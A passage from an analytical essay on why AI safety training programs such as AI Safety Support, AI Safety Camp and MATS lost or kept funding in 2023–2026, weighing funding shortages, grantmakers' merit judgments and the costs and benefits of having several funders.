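Hepburn may not be the only organiser the field lost this way. After his announcement, several people told him about their own experiences with funders. Some had received grants more than once and then left their projects, or the field, because they did not want to apply again. At least one had drafted a public account but did not feel comfortable publishing it. Hepburn admitted that he was hearing more bad stories because he had announced the closure, so his contacts are a poor guide to how common this is. But people who leave quietly do not appear in lists of rejected applications, so a fund that looked only at its own records would probably undercount them.

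Some of the work continued after July 2023. The Australian charity behind the organisation, AI Safety Support Ltd, went on supporting other projects, which presumably let it pay MATS stipends in 2025. The Slack group stayed open, though Hepburn wanted someone else to take it over. He moved to Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that Apart Research later used, and a volunteer group called AI Safety Quest took up some of the work with newcomers. The person-to-person help was harder to replace. One commenter described it as most useful to people without a close connection to the field's inner circles, who are also the least able to find a substitute. Another had hoped that AI Safety Support would be able to sponsor work visas in Britain, and said the closure might affect a decision about moving there.

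### Graduates without a next grant

A funding shortage can also waste the work of a program that stays open. MATS, then called SERI MATS, kept running through 2023, but many of its participants needed grants to continue the research they had begun there. In Linch's fundraising post that August, Habryka wrote that a large number of them had applied to the LTFF. He called these applications highly time-sensitive and better than usual, and said that lack of money was blocking solid grants he could evaluate fairly directly.

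An entry program produces little of its value during the program itself. Most of it comes from what participants do afterwards, and a short research fellowship often ends before its fellows have finished a project or found a job. MATS's stipend and compute for a summer 2026 fellow came to $27,000. If 60% of fellows stay in research, that is $45,000 for each one who stays. If a shortage of follow-on grants cuts the share to 30%, it is $90,000, although the program is just as good as before. (The percentages are invented.)

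Graduates also cost less to support than new entrants. The LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600, about enough to keep a trained researcher working for some months. To bring a newcomer to the same point, a funder would have to pay for the fellowship as well as the follow-on grant, without knowing whether the newcomer would be any good. A graduate has already spent weeks working under an experienced researcher who can vouch for them. This may be why Habryka rated the applications so highly.

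They were urgent because the fellowships were ending in the summer and donors were likely to give later. Habryka expected more and larger funders to step in by December, but thought a donation in August would do substantially more good because many time-sensitive projects would probably go unfunded in between. A graduate whose stipend stops in August has to live on savings until December or take another job.

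Concentration made the problem worse because the same fund supported both the training program and its graduates. The LTFF had earlier given $316,000 to an eight-week round of SERI MATS, and it was now the obvious place for the program's graduates to apply for funding. People who had entered the field with LTFF money were likely to need more of it a few months later, and in 2023 that need coincided with the fund's shortfall.

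We only partly know what happened to these applicants. The shortage probably only delayed the MATS fellows who received LTFF grants that October. Others may have found money elsewhere, worked unpaid or taken jobs. A list of grants doesn't record who stopped waiting, so the number of researchers lost could be anything from none to a sizeable part of the group. The October grants suggest that Habryka was right about the demand and perhaps too gloomy about how long the funding gap would last.

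### Burnout, communication and the number of funders

Linsefors wrote that, as far as she knew, AI Safety Support closed entirely for lack of funding. Hepburn, who knows his own motives better than she does, gave both burnout and money as reasons. By the time he announced the closure, he had decided that even a full grant would only take him to the next round of applications, and he did not want to be running the organisation then. This is why he said he wasn't looking for money even though the organisation had run out of it.

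The two causes are hard to separate, because much of the burnout came from seeking funds. Hepburn said that not wanting to apply again was a core part of his decision. He later realised that he had already given up while still waiting for an answer. A quicker answer might have kept him for another year or more. But he left open the possibility of someone else restarting AI Safety Support, and apparently nobody did. An organisation that depends so heavily on one person is fragile even if it has many funders.

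Hepburn's experience with the SFF is another difficulty for the view. He recalled winning a grant in one round and being refused in a later one, which he thought was fair at the time because the newer projects were so clearly good. He does not date the refusal or say which project it concerned. If it was AI Safety Support, the organisation had a second large funder, which turned it down after comparing it with others. That would weaken the claim that it closed only because one fund was stuck, though the refusal could also reflect a shortage of money across the field.

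Poor communication explains much of what happened. Even with the same shortage, staff and funders, the LTFF could have told applicants in early July that their applications were above its usual bar but that it had no money to pay them yet. Hepburn thought this information could have been critical, and he was probably right, since it answered the donor's main worry. It might not have been enough, because the donor may have had other doubts, and Hepburn's is the only account of the conversation.

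Hepburn's proposals were also mostly about communication. He wanted firm decision dates that a fund could easily meet. He also wanted fixed rounds, in which the fund would collect donations and applications over the same 90 days, rank the applications and publish how much good work it had left unfunded. Applicants who lost out would then know that a lack of money was the reason. One of the LTFF's grantmakers replied that a fair share of the fund's most valuable grants needed a very quick answer, and that some applications took much longer to assess than others. The grantmaker argued that fixed rounds would make easy cases wait too long and force the fund to reject hard ones that might be good. Hepburn acknowledged such trade-offs but defended the rounds, arguing that separate services should handle the urgent and the difficult applications.

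Better communication was possible. Habryka's organisation ran the Lightspeed Grants round, which distributed about $10 million. He said that every applicant heard within two weeks whether they would get an early grant, and that final decisions came at the announced deadline or perhaps a week or two later. Hepburn remembered a longer delay but still thought the round was far better than the LTFF because applicants had a clear date from the start.

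Funding concentration made the LTFF's silence more damaging. The donor deferred to the LTFF because it was the field's main assessor of small projects, and Hepburn could not easily complain to a fund that he might need again. If four funds of similar standing had been looking at AI Safety Support, the donor would have inferred much less from one slow answer. A single fund that communicated well could have prevented the misunderstanding, but every applicant would still have been vulnerable to its next mistake.

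The MATS graduates are stronger evidence against relying on a few funders, although their program stayed open. An honest email in July would have helped them plan, but they would still have needed money for rent in August. Open Philanthropy was not taking open applications for direct safety research, so a graduate the LTFF could not fund had few other places to apply. Only another funder able to assess small applications quickly, or a larger reserve at the LTFF, could have provided that money.

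## The view that programs closed on merit or for other reasons

AI Safety Camp also ran short of money in the summer of 2023, but in its case a grantmaker who recommended against funding it has said publicly that he thought the camp had got worse. The camp has survived, though its organisers have warned more than once that they might have to stop. Its history is the best evidence for the view that programs lost funding because informed evaluators doubted them, or because of problems that more funders would not have solved.

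### AI Safety Camp's finances

In June 2023 AI Safety Camp froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. The other two organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth edition as volunteers in early 2024. It had 130 participants on 26 projects. Its only funding was $99,000 from the SFF for stipends.

The camp had more in the bank than this suggests. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX money. After FTX collapsed, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case of a clawback, a bankrupt estate's legal demand for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. The tenth edition cost $189,000, so the reserve would have covered a full camp if the organisers had been sure of keeping it. This part of the shortage was unrelated to anyone's opinion of the program. Ellen did ask Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to replace the FTX money,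 but it declined, and he knew of at least one other organisation that got the same answer.

The organisers had started raising money on Manifund a month before the January 2024 appeal. One private donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000, but AI Safety Camp needed $28,000 in Manifund offers to receive any of that $7,000. It passed the threshold, and later that year the organisers found enough money for back pay and salaries for the tenth edition.

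They made another appeal in January 2025. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen reported that the camp had received $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in speculation grants from the SFF over the previous twelve months. The total was $103,000, which is $86,000 less than the tenth edition cost. Ellen did not say where the rest came from. It may have come from the FTX reserve, if the risk of a clawback had passed by then.

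The new appeal had a goal of $300,000, mostly for stipends, but $40,000 would be enough for two organisers to run 25 projects. It raised $45,115. The tenth edition had received 405 applications, 65% more than the one before, so a lack of applicants was not the problem. Linsefors had stepped back by then, and Robert Kralisch took over the research projects.

AI Safety Camp (2025) announced that the eleventh edition would run from January to April 2026, and one participant has written about working on a project. For the twelfth, the camp wanted $126,000 to cover salaries and project costs, and up to $180,000 to build some runway and look for a third organiser. Ellen's fundraising page, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, showed no donations on 24 January 2026. The SFF had promised to match up to $110,000. Only $50,000 of this later remained, presumably because donors had claimed the other $60,000.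 The camp's finances were better than in 2023, but its organisers were still raising money one edition at a time.

### Habryka's case against the camp

Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the LTFF and recommended against a grant. The camp's 2022 edition had relied on established mentors, but the new format let anyone apply to lead a project, write its plan and choose its team. Habryka therefore focused on the project leads. In a comment that AI Safety Camp reproduced under its 2024 appeal, he said that almost none of the leads or their research directions excited him, and that the leads were markedly worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

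Habryka thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but he argued that a good record is weak evidence about a program that has since changed its format and project leaders. The objection is reasonable, because the organisers' appeals relied heavily on what alumni of earlier editions had achieved.

Linsefors replied that the camp was designed to accept a wide range of projects. The organisers required each lead to have thought about the risks of AI and to have a plausible account of how the project would help, and they turned away projects that might do harm. Projects that met these conditions did not compete with one another. She expected any reader to dislike most of the projects on the list, and different readers to like different ones. This explains why Habryka liked few projects, but not why he liked fewer than before. She suggested that the new format had made him judge the camp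 by its projects, or that this batch happened not to suit him.

The later history of the projects gives both Habryka and Linsefors some support. Habryka thought he had been assessing the 2023 virtual camp, the eighth edition. By January 2025, Ellen had counted $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. The eighth edition accounted for $594,000 of this, more than any other, and all of it went to one project on policy for high-risk AI. That sum included $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, which had never funded the camp itself. Linsefors would expect a single success among many projects from an open program, but Habryka had also expected a few good teams. The grants are also better evidence of what appealed to funders than of the quality of the research.

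Thomas Kwa suspected that funders had a good reason to refuse. He argued that the strongest newcomers now went to MATS or straight to AI companies, and he could find only two papers from the camp since 2022, neither of them at a leading conference. Linsefors answered that MATS could replace the camp only if it never turned away anyone worth training, and that some of the camp's participants had gone on to MATS. She also thought that most of the camp's value lay in the skills people gained, which a list of papers would not show.

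Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had given the €5,000. He pointed out that the camp had listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. He thought he might never have entered the field without the 2022 edition, and he believed four of the six people on his team had attended the camp. Such praise comes from people the camp helped. The organisers also reported that one participant regretted joining. Chris Leong, who had taken part in 2020 and returned to lead a project, wanted the organisers to filter projects more strictly.

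### The dispute over an organiser's views

Ellen believes nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and he accepts only projects that aim to stop or slow AI development. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time. For the ninth edition, they split the camp into two streams, and each chose projects independently.

Kwa questioned whether Ellen could tell good research from bad. Ellen had repeatedly shared essays by Forrest Landry arguing that advanced AI is uncontrollable, and Kwa considered them obviously unsound. In a later discussion, Habryka said he did not support the camp mainly because of Ellen's arguments and the way Ellen responded to criticism of them. Otherwise, he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. His best guess was that ending the camp would be slightly good, and he hoped someone else would start something similar.

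If he might have paid for the camp himself under a different organiser, his earlier doubts about its projects were perhaps not decisive. But neither those doubts nor his objection to the organiser was about a lack of money. A grantmaker who distrusts the person running a program has a reason to refuse to fund it even when money is plentiful.

Ellen conceded that some of the essays were too unpolished to share, but he thought critics had dismissed the argument without examining it. He was leading a project with the researcher Anders Sandberg to formalise it mathematically, which the SFF had funded with $305,000. Linsefors said that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that organisers had little to do with projects once they started. Bushnaq had debated the theory with Ellen during the 2022 camp and was sure that Ellen was wrong, but he still thought the camp was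 excellent. He later gave its eleventh edition $5,500.

Habryka had also heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated to join because of Ellen. The rise in applications suggests that such hesitation did not leave the camp short of applicants, though it could still have lost some of the strongest. Ellen's stream has also grown, from 4 of the 29 projects that opened for applications in the ninth edition to about 10 of 29 in the eleventh.

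Some donors objected to the aim of this stream more than to its quality. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked campaigns to stop or pause AI. When AI Safety Camp published its 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested letting donors fund only technical research or only advocacy. The organisers replied that they spent more than half their time on work that served every team, and that separate fundraising could set people in the camp against each other. They later accepted earmarked gifts of at least $5,000. Ellen's stream also brought in money, accounting for $15,000 of the first $20,000 that AI Safety Camp raised towards the SFF's match.

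The camp had a poor relationship with Open Philanthropy for reasons that had little to do with the camp's results. It did not fit the funder's grant programs, and its organisers had not applied to them. Ellen had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and he and Linsefors were unwilling to do that. He also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had hurt the relationship. In their first fundraiser, the organisers partly blamed their situation on having spent little time explaining their views to funders.

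According to the organisers, the SFF and the LTFF also shared an evaluator, so if he was wrong about the camp, that one mistake lost it two chances of a grant. A refusal on merit can therefore do more damage when few people make the decisions.

Linsefors gave a simpler reason for leaving. She was tired of running the same event and wanted to do something else, as she usually did after a few rounds. Chen had wondered whether organisers were leaving for lack of money while donors held back for lack of organisers. Linsefors's answer suggests the camp would have needed a new organiser even with secure funding.

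### What a new researcher costs

The organisers commissioned Arb Research to assess the camp. Its preliminary estimate, which they published in January 2024, was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. Arb surveyed and interviewed alumni about the camp and their later work. An estimate of this kind depends on four quantities:

cost per new researcher = cost of the camp / (participants × share who entered the field × share of those who would not have entered otherwise)

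The last share is the hardest to measure, because alumni have to guess what they would have done without the camp. Ellen's own figures allow a rough check. He counted 43 jobs in AI safety among alumni, and the first nine editions had about 381 participants, so about 11% of them found such jobs. At that rate, an edition with 130 participants would lead to about 15 jobs. At the tenth edition's cost of $189,000, that would be about $13,000 per job if none of those people would have entered the field anyway, and $26,000 if half would have. The count leaves out PhD students and independent researchers and may include some people twice, but the result makes Arb's range plausible and shows how much of it could come from uncertainty about that last share.

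Kwa was cautious about the assessment because the camp had paid for it and because a count of researchers is not very informative if a few people produce most of the valuable work. Arb also had ties to the camp. AI Safety Camp lists it among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp, and Arb's two founders are alumni. Ellen said that Arb had given the main work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report, which would partly answer Kwa's point about counting researchers.

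Neither step addresses Habryka's claim, because Arb's estimate describes past participants and he accepted that the early camps were good. Testing the claim would require comparing people who joined before and after the format changed, allowing the later ones the same number of years to find work.

The estimate makes it harder to reject the camp just because MATS is better. One alumnus of the 2021–22 edition had got more out of MATS but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. The gap may be smaller. The camp's normal budget for its tenth edition was just under $2,000 per participant, while the stipend and compute for one MATS fellow in summer 2026 cost $27,000, about 14 times as much, not counting housing and office space. Even at that ratio, the camp can help each participant much less than MATS does and still be a good use of money.

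### MATS during the shortage

While AI Safety Camp's organisers were working unpaid, Open Philanthropy gave MATS about $3.4 million. It made the grant in November 2023, three months after the LTFF had raised its threshold to 2.9. The grant was nearly two thirds of what the LTFF paid out in total between May 2023 and March 2024.

The grant seriously weakens the claim that programs close because they rely on one large funder. MATS relied heavily on Open Philanthropy and came through the worst year because Open Philanthropy kept funding it. A program with the same budget from ten small donors might have done worse in 2023, when the LTFF expected much less money from the public than it had received in 2022. A large funder with money in reserve can also approve a year's budget in one decision, which lets the organisers plan ahead.

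The evidence also fits the view that funders were choosing on merit. Habryka, who turned down the camp, was enthusiastic that summer about applications from MATS graduates. But Open Philanthropy's programs favoured selective training of highly promising people, which MATS offers. The camp deliberately takes people whom selective programs miss. As far as the camp's account shows, Open Philanthropy never compared the cost of producing a researcher through each program. Funders favoured a particular idea of a good program, and an organiser with a different idea had few other sources of funding.

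The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since supported MATS too. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $289,000 in general support for MATS, enough to pay the stipends and compute of about ten summer fellows at $27,000 each. MATS has trained more than a hundred fellows a year on average, so most of its money in 2026 must come from larger grants, probably including some from Coefficient Giving. If so, MATS would still be vulnerable to its main funder changing its mind, even though that funder protected it in 2023.

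### Why falling below the bar does not settle the matter

Before Arkose closed, several funders told the nonprofit, which served experienced machine learning professionals, that it was close to their funding bar. This can be read as a judgment on merit, since the funders preferred other projects. But a program just below the bar might well have received a grant in a year when funders had slightly more money.

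The LTFF's rising thresholds show how this works. The applicants' scores in this table are invented, but the thresholds, in brackets, are real.

| Score | Before November 2022 (2.0) | November 2022 to July 2023 (2.5) | August 2023 (2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 2.7 | Funded | Funded | Refused |
| 2.3 | Funded | Refused | Refused |
| 1.6 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

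The program that scored 2.3 is no worse in 2023 than in 2022, but it loses its grant. Only the program that scored 1.6 would have been below the bar throughout. In August 2023, the other two refused applicants could also truthfully have been told that they were below the bar. The master's graduate in Zhang and Parikh's list of hypothetical grants is in the same position, since the LTFF could fund that application with a budget of about $5 million but not with $1 million.

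Merit still determines which programs lose their funding first. A fund that has to cut a quarter of its grants should cut the ones it rates lowest, so the programs that lose funding will tend to have weaker proposals than those that keep it. A funder may therefore be right that a rejected program was weaker than its competitors, while the organisers are also right that a shortage closed it.

A critic could also say that the bar for funding was unusually low in 2022, and that programs that struggled in 2023 had never been strong enough to last. The FTX Future Fund was making large grants in 2022, and some projects may have received money only because so much was available. AI Safety Camp and AI Safety Support both had money from FTX before it collapsed. The LTFF's bar gives this view some support, since it remained higher after the fund recovered than it had been in early 2022.

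AI Safety Camp's applications to the SFF show how much a decision can depend on the round. In the year to January 2025, the camp received speculation grants but no main grant. According to Ellen, one evaluator called himself a big believer in the project, and the general explanation was that the SFF had about a hundred projects to consider and money had become tighter. The SFF seems to have refused the main grant for lack of money, though we have only the feedback that the camp chose to pass on.

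In the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp. The fund had expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in total but recommended $34.3 million. All of the camp's money came from one of the round's two specialised panels, the Freedom Track, which had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million but recommended $14 million. The camp also accepted $110,000 of its grant as a match, and applicants received a higher evaluation under the fund's system for doing this. The larger amount of money available and the camp's willingness to accept matching conditions may both have helped it get the grant.

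But the result also depended on who was judging. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended $289,000 for MATS and nothing for the camp, while the three on the Freedom Track recommended money for the camp and none for MATS. A simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's views recommended nothing for either. Two of the three Freedom Track evaluators had publicly praised the camp. Zvi Mowshowitz had written that he would start with it if he were to back a program for new talent, and Nell Watson had run projects there and given it $200. Their familiarity with the camp may have improved their judgment of it or biased them in its favor.

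Evaluators compare what the next dollar would do at each organisation, so a panel may recommend nothing for a program it considers worthwhile. Experienced people also reached opposite conclusions about which of the same two programs to fund in the same year, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a program is bad.

### Telling a merit refusal from a shortage refusal

The most direct test is whether the funder would have made the grant at the previous year's bar. A fund that scores applications can answer this by telling the applicant its score and the thresholds for both years. Under the thresholds in the table, an application refused in 2023 with a score of 2.3 would have been refused for lack of money, and one with a score of 1.6 on merit. Habryka did not publish a score for the camp, but he thought its closure would be slightly good, so he probably placed it below any recent bar. Arkose's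 funders placed it close to their bar, so a fairly small increase in the bar could have led them to refuse it funding.

If a funder supports the same plan once its money returns, its earlier refusal was probably due to a shortage. The SFF's grant to the camp in 2025 fits this pattern, although the evaluators had changed. The LTFF's funding bar was back to its early 2023 level by the spring of 2024, but Ellen listed no LTFF grant among the camp's income for the year to January 2025. That would suggest a refusal on merit if the camp had applied again, but he did not say whether it had. This comparison is impossible for AI Safety Support, which closed before the LTFF decided.

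Linsefors observed that Habryka stopped supporting the camp at the same time as funding for AI safety fell sharply, which suggests that a higher bar for funding played some part. But the camp was also changing its format around then, and Habryka gave that as his reason. When a program changes and money runs short in the same year, the date of a refusal doesn't show which of the two caused it.

Specific reasons are more useful. If a grantmaker names a fault that would matter in any year, such as weak project leads, the organisers can try to fix it and other donors can check it. AI Safety Camp later promised to examine research assumptions more rigorously when choosing projects, which partly addresses Habryka's first objection. Hearing that they were close to the bar was much less useful to Arkose's organisers, unless the funders also told them what would have put them above it.

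## The view that more funders would make programs durable

The basic argument for having more funders is that a program one funder turns down, on merit or for lack of money, can carry on if another accepts it. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, agrees. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, its appeal to wealthy donors, is the fullest statement of the argument. It was published in October 2025, a month before the organization changed its name from Open Philanthropy.

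### Open Philanthropy's argument

Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes find an outstanding project that Good Ventures, their main backer, chooses not to support. They give the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. This affects entry programs less, since a machine learning course is rarely political. But a program can be a poor fit for other reasons, as AI Safety Camp was, and would then benefit from a funder with different tastes.

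Policy groups also need varied backers to do their work. Politicians notice who pays an advocacy group, so a right-of-centre group benefits from right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Among entry programs, this applies mainly to those that train people for government, since a student on a research stipend has little reason to care who paid for it. However, many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, and an entry program might want the same so that it can survive losing a funder.

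The third reason, that other funders can correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots, applies fully to entry programs. Open Philanthropy admitted it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent pooled fund, was already making grants in that area, and Open Philanthropy was still catching up in 2025. In summer 2023, when MATS graduates were waiting for the LTFF, a second funder that valued technical research more could have kept some of them working.

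Open Philanthropy's last reason is that the whole field needs more money. It estimates that philanthropic spending on climate change was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. The comparison shows that the field is small, but the value of the next grant depends on which projects still need funding. Arkose's near misses are better evidence of whether entry programs need more money.

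Open Philanthropy estimates that it can usually point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures still makes. It published no calculation for this estimate, and it was writing to attract donors who could give at least $250,000 a year.

Part of the multiple could come from the limits that grantees set on one funder's share, since these can make each outside dollar bring in about one more from Good Ventures. Suppose a grant does g times as much good per dollar as a marginal one, and the extra Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have gone to a marginal grant. The outside dollar does g units of good and moving the other dollar adds g − 1, so the donor's total effect is

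g + (g − 1) = 2g − 1

A grant 1.5 times as good as the marginal one would then count as twice as good, and one 3 times as good would count as 5 times as good. Open Philanthropy does not say whether it counted this way. If it did, a donor to an entry program without such a limit should expect a smaller multiple.

The appeal also conflicts somewhat with the point about blind spots, because Open Philanthropy's own staff were advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. Open Philanthropy seems aware of this and welcomed Longview Philanthropy and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent advisers.

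### Ways to add funders

The simplest method is for a program to set a ceiling on its largest funder's share. If the ceiling is c and all other donors together give X, the largest funder can give at most

L = X × c / (1 − c)

With a ceiling of 50%, L equals X, so the ceiling acts as an implicit one-to-one match. Suppose a program needs $400,000 and has raised $150,000 from other donors. The large funder is willing to give the remaining $250,000, but the ceiling limits it to $150,000, leaving the program $100,000 short. If anyone else gave another $50,000, the large funder could also give $50,000 more, which would close the gap.

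By the same arithmetic, a program at its ceiling loses $100,000 in all when a small donor who gave $50,000 leaves, unless it relaxes the rule. In return, it keeps half its income if the large funder pulls out. Its effective number of funders is 2 if one donor supplies the other half, and close to 4 if a great many small donors do.

Some funders offer a formal match, with terms set in advance. Open Philanthropy has occasionally offered one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors, and the lasting benefit comes from donors who keep giving after the match ends. A more generous match raises more money but leaves the program more dependent on the matching funder. That funder supplies half the total at one to one, and two thirds at the two-to-one rate the LTFF received in 2023.

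Regranting, the model behind Manifund's budgets for individual experts, lets someone who already knows an organiser approve a small pilot without waiting for a funding round. But it can make a program's income look more varied than it is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund, all from Jaan Tallinn. The money was for general support, so some of it may have gone on running costs. Still, a camp with grants from all three and from the SFF would list four funders, even though Tallinn could have funded part of every grant.

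Alumni and the public can donate outside grant rounds, usually without conditions, as Lucius Bushnaq has done for AI Safety Camp. If one in ten of the roughly 381 participants in the camp's first nine editions gave $500 a year, the camp would collect about $19,000, a tenth of what its tenth edition cost. New programs have no alumni to ask, and the same few funders pay for the jobs of many alumni of older programs.

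Programs can also sell services, as Apart Research does when other organisations commission its hackathons. A course could charge employers to train their staff while staying free for newcomers. This income does not depend on a grantmaker's opinion, but organisers who need customers may gradually neglect the people who can't pay.

### How the S-process divides money

The SFF's S-process is meant to let one donor draw on many people's judgment. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each project, given what it already has. The funder then decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software calculates the grants.

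In an earlier round that distributed $9.6 million, the software simulated each evaluator. The simulated evaluators took turns allocating $1,000 to whichever project their real counterpart valued most at that point. In an invented example with larger steps, two evaluators, A and B, have scored the first, second and third $50,000 that each of three programs might receive.

| Program | A's scores | B's scores |
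|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 10, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Camp | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 2 |
| Hackathons | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 2, 1 |

The funder has $250,000 and trusts A slightly more than B, so A directs $150,000 and B directs $100,000. A goes first and gives $50,000 to the fellowship. B gives $50,000 to the camp. A then gives the fellowship a second $50,000, which scores 8. B gives the camp a second $50,000, which scores 6, compared with 5 for the hackathons. A's last $50,000 also goes to the fellowship. The fellowship ends up with $150,000, the camp with $100,000 and the hackathons with nothing.

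If the funder had averaged the scores, the camp and the hackathons would have received $50,000 each. Under the S-process, the camp gets more because B is enthusiastic about it, even though A considers it nearly worthless. The hackathons get less because both evaluators like them but neither puts them first. The choice of whom to follow matters just as much, since the camp would get nothing and the hackathons would get $100,000 if the funder followed only A.

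The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its grant process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2024, its six main-track evaluators recommended $639,000 for MATS and $294,000 for Apart Research. The two specialised panels and the simulated average evaluator recommended nothing for either. A different main panel might have recommended nothing as well. The process gave both programs several chances to find a supporter, but all the money came from Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, uses the same process with several funders.

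The scoring can put modest programs at a disadvantage. In the earlier round, evaluators set a value v for a project's first dollar and an amount M beyond which more money would be useless. By default, the value fell in a straight line between the two. If money runs out when the next dollar is worth c, the project receives

M × (1 − c/v)

With v at 10 and c at 5, a camp that could use at most $100,000 gets $50,000, while a program whose first dollar is just as valuable but that could use up to $400,000 gets $200,000. Evaluators could bend the line to correct for this, but organisers still had a reason to ask for more than they needed.

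### FAR.AI's commitments from several funders

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, has attracted several large funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments from 2025. The main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Another is the AI Safety Fund, backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. FAR.AI expects this mix to help it offer long-term jobs, stay independent and cope with changes in funding. It also plans to start its own fellowships and internships for at least 20 people a year.

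The largest funder's share is unknown because FAR.AI did not publish how much each funder promised. If the five named supporters had promised equal amounts, the effective number of funders would be 5. If one had promised 80% and the others 5% each, it would be about 1.5, and losing the largest would leave about $6 million of the $30 million. The SFF's share was probably small. It recommended $383,000 for FAR.AI in 2024, and a similar grant would be just over 1% of the 2025 total. Open Philanthropy has also funded CSET, so some of CSET's support for FAR.AI may have come from Good Ventures. FAR.AI is less exposed than a program with one grant, but it could still depend heavily on one donor.

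FAR.AI's research probably helped it raise this money. It called the funding a vote of confidence in its research agenda and planned first to expand its technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30. A funder of science can pay for work on deception in AI models without an opinion on how to train newcomers. The fellows can then share the offices, managers and mentors that research grants already pay for. A program that only trains people has to persuade each funder that the training is worth the money.

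The SFF's 2024 recommendations complicate this a little, since MATS, a training program, received more than FAR.AI, a research group. But FAR.AI was the only one of the three to get something from every panel, though two of the amounts were only $11,000 and $21,000. A research organisation may appeal to a wider range of funders without necessarily getting more from any one of them. If so, a camp or course can't expect to match FAR.AI's success simply by sending out more applications.

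### The costs of having many funders

The most obvious cost is the organisers' time. Suppose an application takes 20 hours, a report on a grant takes 10, and one application in three succeeds. A program that needs $250,000 would spend about 70 hours getting and reporting on one grant of that size. If it needed ten grants of $25,000, it would spend 700 hours, or about four months of one person's work. At the $7,000 a month that AI Safety Camp budgeted for an organiser, that is $28,000 instead of $2,800. Four months is also half of all the organiser time in the camp's bare-bones edition. (The hours and success rate are invented.)

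Funders can reduce this work by sharing applications and accepting the same report. In the SFF's 2024 round, all twelve evaluators could consider the application of a program that had won a speculation grant. This saves organisers from writing twelve applications, though they may still have to answer questions from many people.

Different funders may also want different things. AI Safety Camp has already had donors who liked its technical research but not its campaigning. If several funders restrict their grants to stipends, a program may still lack money for its other costs. A program with several funders can more easily refuse an unwelcome condition, but only if it can afford to lose that grant. General support from at least one or two funders would help more than another restricted grant.

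Adding a source of income can discourage donations. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book, feels they have done their part, and ignores an appeal for money. The museum makes $15 on the book and loses a $150 donation. Similarly, someone who sees a large foundation's name on a program's website may decide the program does not need their $500.

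A more serious objection is that a weak program can usually find a supporter if it asks enough funders. Suppose each funder would accept a sound program half the time and a weak one 10% of the time, and the funders decide independently. With five funders instead of one, a sound program's chance of at least one grant rises from 50% to 97%, but a weak program's chance rises from 10% to 41%. If equal numbers of sound and weak programs apply, the share of funded programs that are weak rises from 17% to 30%.

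In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute even though two evaluators publicly disendorsed the grant. The institute isn't an entry program, and its critics may have been wrong, but the grant shows that one panel's enthusiasm can outweigh other people's objections.

A ceiling on any one funder's share is a partial answer, because a program with a 50% ceiling needs at least two funders. If two of the five funders must say yes, the sound program's chance is 81% and the weak one's is 8%. Compared with relying on a single funder, this greatly improves the sound program's chance and slightly reduces the weak one's. These figures hold only if the funders judge independently and don't rely on each other's opinions. Requiring a second funder can also be hard on a new pilot, whose organizers may know only one funder willing to risk supporting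 it.

For entry programs, funding some weak projects seems tolerable as long as grants are small. A weak camp wastes money and a few months of its participants' time, and a funder can stop supporting it after one edition. A good program that closes may lose its organisers for good. The tradeoff would be different for a project that could do serious harm.

### Evidence from other nonprofits

Researchers have studied funding diversification among ordinary nonprofits for decades. The largest study here, *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019), used tax filings from 272,729 American charities between 2005 and 2015. It counted a charity as dissolved if it failed to file for three years in a row and permanently lost its tax exemption. By this measure, 9,663 (3.5%) dissolved.

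They measured diversification from the shares of income that came from contributions, fees for services, investments and everything else:

D = (1 − (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)) / (1 − 1/4)

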